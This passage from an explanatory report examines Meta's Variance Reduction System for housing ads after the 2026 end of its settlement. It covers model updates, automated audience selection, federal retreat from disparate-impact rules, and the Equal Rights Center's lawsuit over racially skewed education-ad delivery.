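| Housing ad's value per 1,000 impressions | $20 | $15 | $24 | $12 |
| Value after VRS | $16 | $18 | $19.20 | $14.40 |
| Winner against the $17 rival | Rival | Housing ad | Housing ad | Rival |

VRS moves the housing ad from group A to group B with the old model but changes nothing with the new one. It would still detect the gap after every batch and adjust bids in the right direction, but never by enough to reach the multiplier of at least 1.42 needed to win in group B. Real auctions vary more than this example, so the correction would probably weaken rather than fail completely.

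The network that decides whose bids to raise could also become outdated, because it relies on summaries of users' activity that another model produces. If Meta replaced that model without retraining VRS, the same numbers might describe different people. Retraining VRS on richer summaries could improve it, because they would contain more information about a user's probable race or gender. Meta would have to measure the results to find out whether VRS had become better or worse.

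Andromeda raises a different problem because VRS works by changing bids. A higher bid can't help an apartment ad that an earlier stage has already dropped from a user's list of candidates, unless that stage uses the adjusted bid. Meta's 2023 descriptions of VRS don't establish how it would work with Andromeda, which was announced almost two years later.

The 2023 targets could have accommodated all of this because they applied to results and would have covered any new model Meta introduced. This was an advantage over rules about particular inputs or formulas, but it lasted only as long as somebody measured the results and Meta had to act on them. A new ranking model could now eliminate the margins Meta had in mid-2024 without any outsider noticing.

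### When software chooses the eligible audience

The eligible audience is a fair benchmark for VRS only if the advertiser's targeting is reasonably balanced.

For many kinds of ads, Meta now encourages advertisers to let its Advantage+ software find the audience. Advertisers can suggest whom to reach, and the software can look beyond that group. If Meta used similar software to define the eligible audience for housing ads, VRS could treat a skewed audience as the correct one.

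Special Ad Audiences, which Meta withdrew in 2022, illustrate the danger. In the 2019 test by Sapiezynski and colleagues, ads aimed at an audience built from a list of women reached viewers who were about 91% female. If the eligible audience had the same makeup, an ad with 91% of its impressions among women would have a variance of zero, and Meta would count it as a success. If men began to see more of the ad, VRS would steer delivery back toward women.

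The coverage targets therefore depended on the ban on Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences, and both the targets and the ban ended with the settlement. Meta no longer needs the government's approval under that agreement to offer housing advertisers such a tool. A future agreement would need to check delivery against the eligible audience, and also check the eligible audience against something Meta doesn't control, such as the area's adult population.

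### Federal policy since 2025

While the settlement was still in force, the federal government turned against disparate impact, one of the two legal theories behind it. In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". It told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to the National Apartment Association's *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". VRS exists to correct outcomes, so it is hard to imagine the Trump administration negotiating it.

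HUD, which had brought the original charge against Facebook, also changed its policy. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that HUD decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination and revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act. It is unclear whether the revoked documents included HUD's 2024 guidance on digital advertising. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, a civil rights law for programs that receive federal money, but that change did not directly affect Meta's housing ads.

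HUD's proposal of January 14, 2026 does bear on them. It would delete the department's three-step test for disparate-impact cases and the sentence in its rules that allows a violation without discriminatory intent (Federal Register, 2026). HUD argued that courts should decide these questions. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, still described the rule as a proposal on April 27, and there is no clear sign that HUD has finalized it since.

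Even a final rule would not change the Fair Housing Act or overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*. Financial Services Perspectives notes that federal courts could keep hearing disparate-impact claims under that decision. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it doesn't stop a renter or a fair housing group from suing. Without HUD's test to rely on, their lawyers would have to argue over who must prove what, though judges could still adopt a similar test from earlier cases.

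The larger loss is probably the government as a plaintiff. The Justice Department could buy more than 150 test ads, negotiate with Meta for years and insist on monthly discussions of unfinished software, which few private groups can do. The department could still claim intentional discrimination, as it did in 2022, but that claim would be much harder to make when a skew comes from neutral predictions.

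### The correction as evidence, and as a legal risk

VRS may still matter in court even if Meta has switched it off. A plaintiff who had to propose a less discriminatory way to deliver Meta's ads could offer only a theory before 2023, but could now point to software that Meta built and ran on real housing ads while continuing to sell advertising.

Meta could make a serious argument that VRS did not serve its interests equally well, since it raised costs and sometimes reduced the number of people an ad reached. But the plaintiff could also propose the cheaper split campaigns from the 2025 audit, and Meta would have to explain why neither alternative was practical.

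Keeping VRS also carries a legal risk, because a white user or an advertiser might claim that adjusting delivery by estimated race is itself disparate treatment. Until June 2026, Meta could answer that it was following a court order, and Judge Koeltl's court remained available to resolve challenges to the practices the settlement required. Without that protection, Meta would have to defend VRS as its own choice while federal policy opposes remedies based on group outcomes.

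Plaintiffs can therefore accuse Meta of abandoning a less discriminatory alternative if it drops VRS, and other plaintiffs can accuse it of using race if it keeps VRS. Saying nothing reduces the risk of both lawsuits, which may be one reason Meta has stayed silent, though it has not explained why.

### The education-ads lawsuit

The most advanced test of these issues since the settlement concerns education ads, which VRS doesn't cover. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a local court in Washington, D.C. It alleged that Meta's delivery algorithm disproportionately steered for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had reported this pattern in their 2024 audit.

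The group sued under two District of Columbia laws. The Human Rights Act requires businesses open to the public to give everyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services, regardless of race. The Consumer Protection Procedures Act bans unfair and deceptive trade practices, and a violation of the Human Rights Act can also violate this law.

On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss any part of the case. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, she accepted that Meta's platforms could count as places of public accommodation and that personalized advertising could count as a service to users. On this view, a user who gets worse ads because of race receives a worse service, even if the advertiser never meant to exclude anyone.

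Meta wanted the judge to apply a narrower provision, which bans ads indicating that a business will refuse service to certain people. She replied that the center was not complaining about the content of the ads. Her reasoning avoids the difficulty that the Fair Housing Act's advertising rule creates for cases about ad delivery.

She also found that the center had identified a particular practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a racial disparity, which was enough for a disparate-impact claim to continue. She wrote little about what causes the skew. She treated the algorithm as steering ads "based on" race because, at this stage, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Meta can argue later that rival bids or users' own behavior caused the disparity.

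The judge held that Section 230 protects Meta only from claims over harm that originates in other people's content. The colleges wrote the ads, but the alleged harm came from Meta's decision about whom to show them to. It did not matter that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads. The order follows a 2024 decision by another judge of the same court. It also takes much the same view of ad delivery as the *Liapes* court in California, though neither ruling binds courts in other states.

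Meta objected that the center had not alleged how many Black users in Washington had received such ads or been harmed by them. The judge could let the case continue without resolving this, but it could become a serious problem for the center because the researchers had run their test ads in North Carolina. To prove its case, the center will need evidence about Washington, which Meta is much better placed to provide.

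The lawsuit could therefore produce the kind of evidence that Guidehouse never had. The center can request internal records on how the algorithm works and who saw real ads, although the court may keep much of that material confidential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing in November 2025. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the center, still presented it as an active challenge in September 2026 in *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*, and no later ruling appears to be public.

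### Consumer protection as another route

The second part of the lawsuit accuses Meta of misleading people. Meta tells users that it shows them the most relevant ads. The center argues that this claim is deceptive if the company chooses education ads partly by race and doesn't disclose it. Under the District's law, the center doesn't have to prove that Meta meant to deceive anyone or that any particular user believed the claim.

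In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) recommends this approach to state attorneys general and civil rights groups. He formerly led the legal team that developed the lawsuit, so he is not neutral. He mainly argues that the test for an unfair or deceptive practice differs from the test for disparate impact, and could survive if courts weakened the disparate impact test. He cites two cases from 1968 in which the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising apartments without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants.

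The comparison is limited because those landlords had a policy of refusing Black tenants, while Meta says it ranks ads by relevance. Meta might also be able to end the deception by explaining its system more honestly, without changing who sees an ad. That would do little for users who still don't see ads for public colleges. The claim under the Human Rights Act is more useful for changing delivery itself.

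Brody also uses railroad cases to challenge the defense that Meta's predictions are accurate. In 1941 and 1950, the Supreme Court rejected arguments that low average demand from Black passengers justified denying an individual passenger equal service. Brody reasons that a platform likewise can't withhold an opportunity from someone because other people of the same race tend not to want it.

This is persuasive when a model uses race or a close substitute to fill gaps in its data about a person, but less so when it relies on that person's own clicks. A railroad passenger had also asked for a particular service, while a Facebook user usually hasn't asked to see a college ad. Deciding which comparison fits Meta would require evidence about what its models learn from each user's data.

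States can pursue these claims without waiting for a change in federal policy. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain in force, including in housing, lending, employment and education, and said they would continue to enforce them. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had sued Facebook over housing ads in 2018, welcomed the guidance (NFHA, 2026). But the guidance alone doesn't require Meta to run VRS or report its results. That would take a new settlement, a court order or a law.
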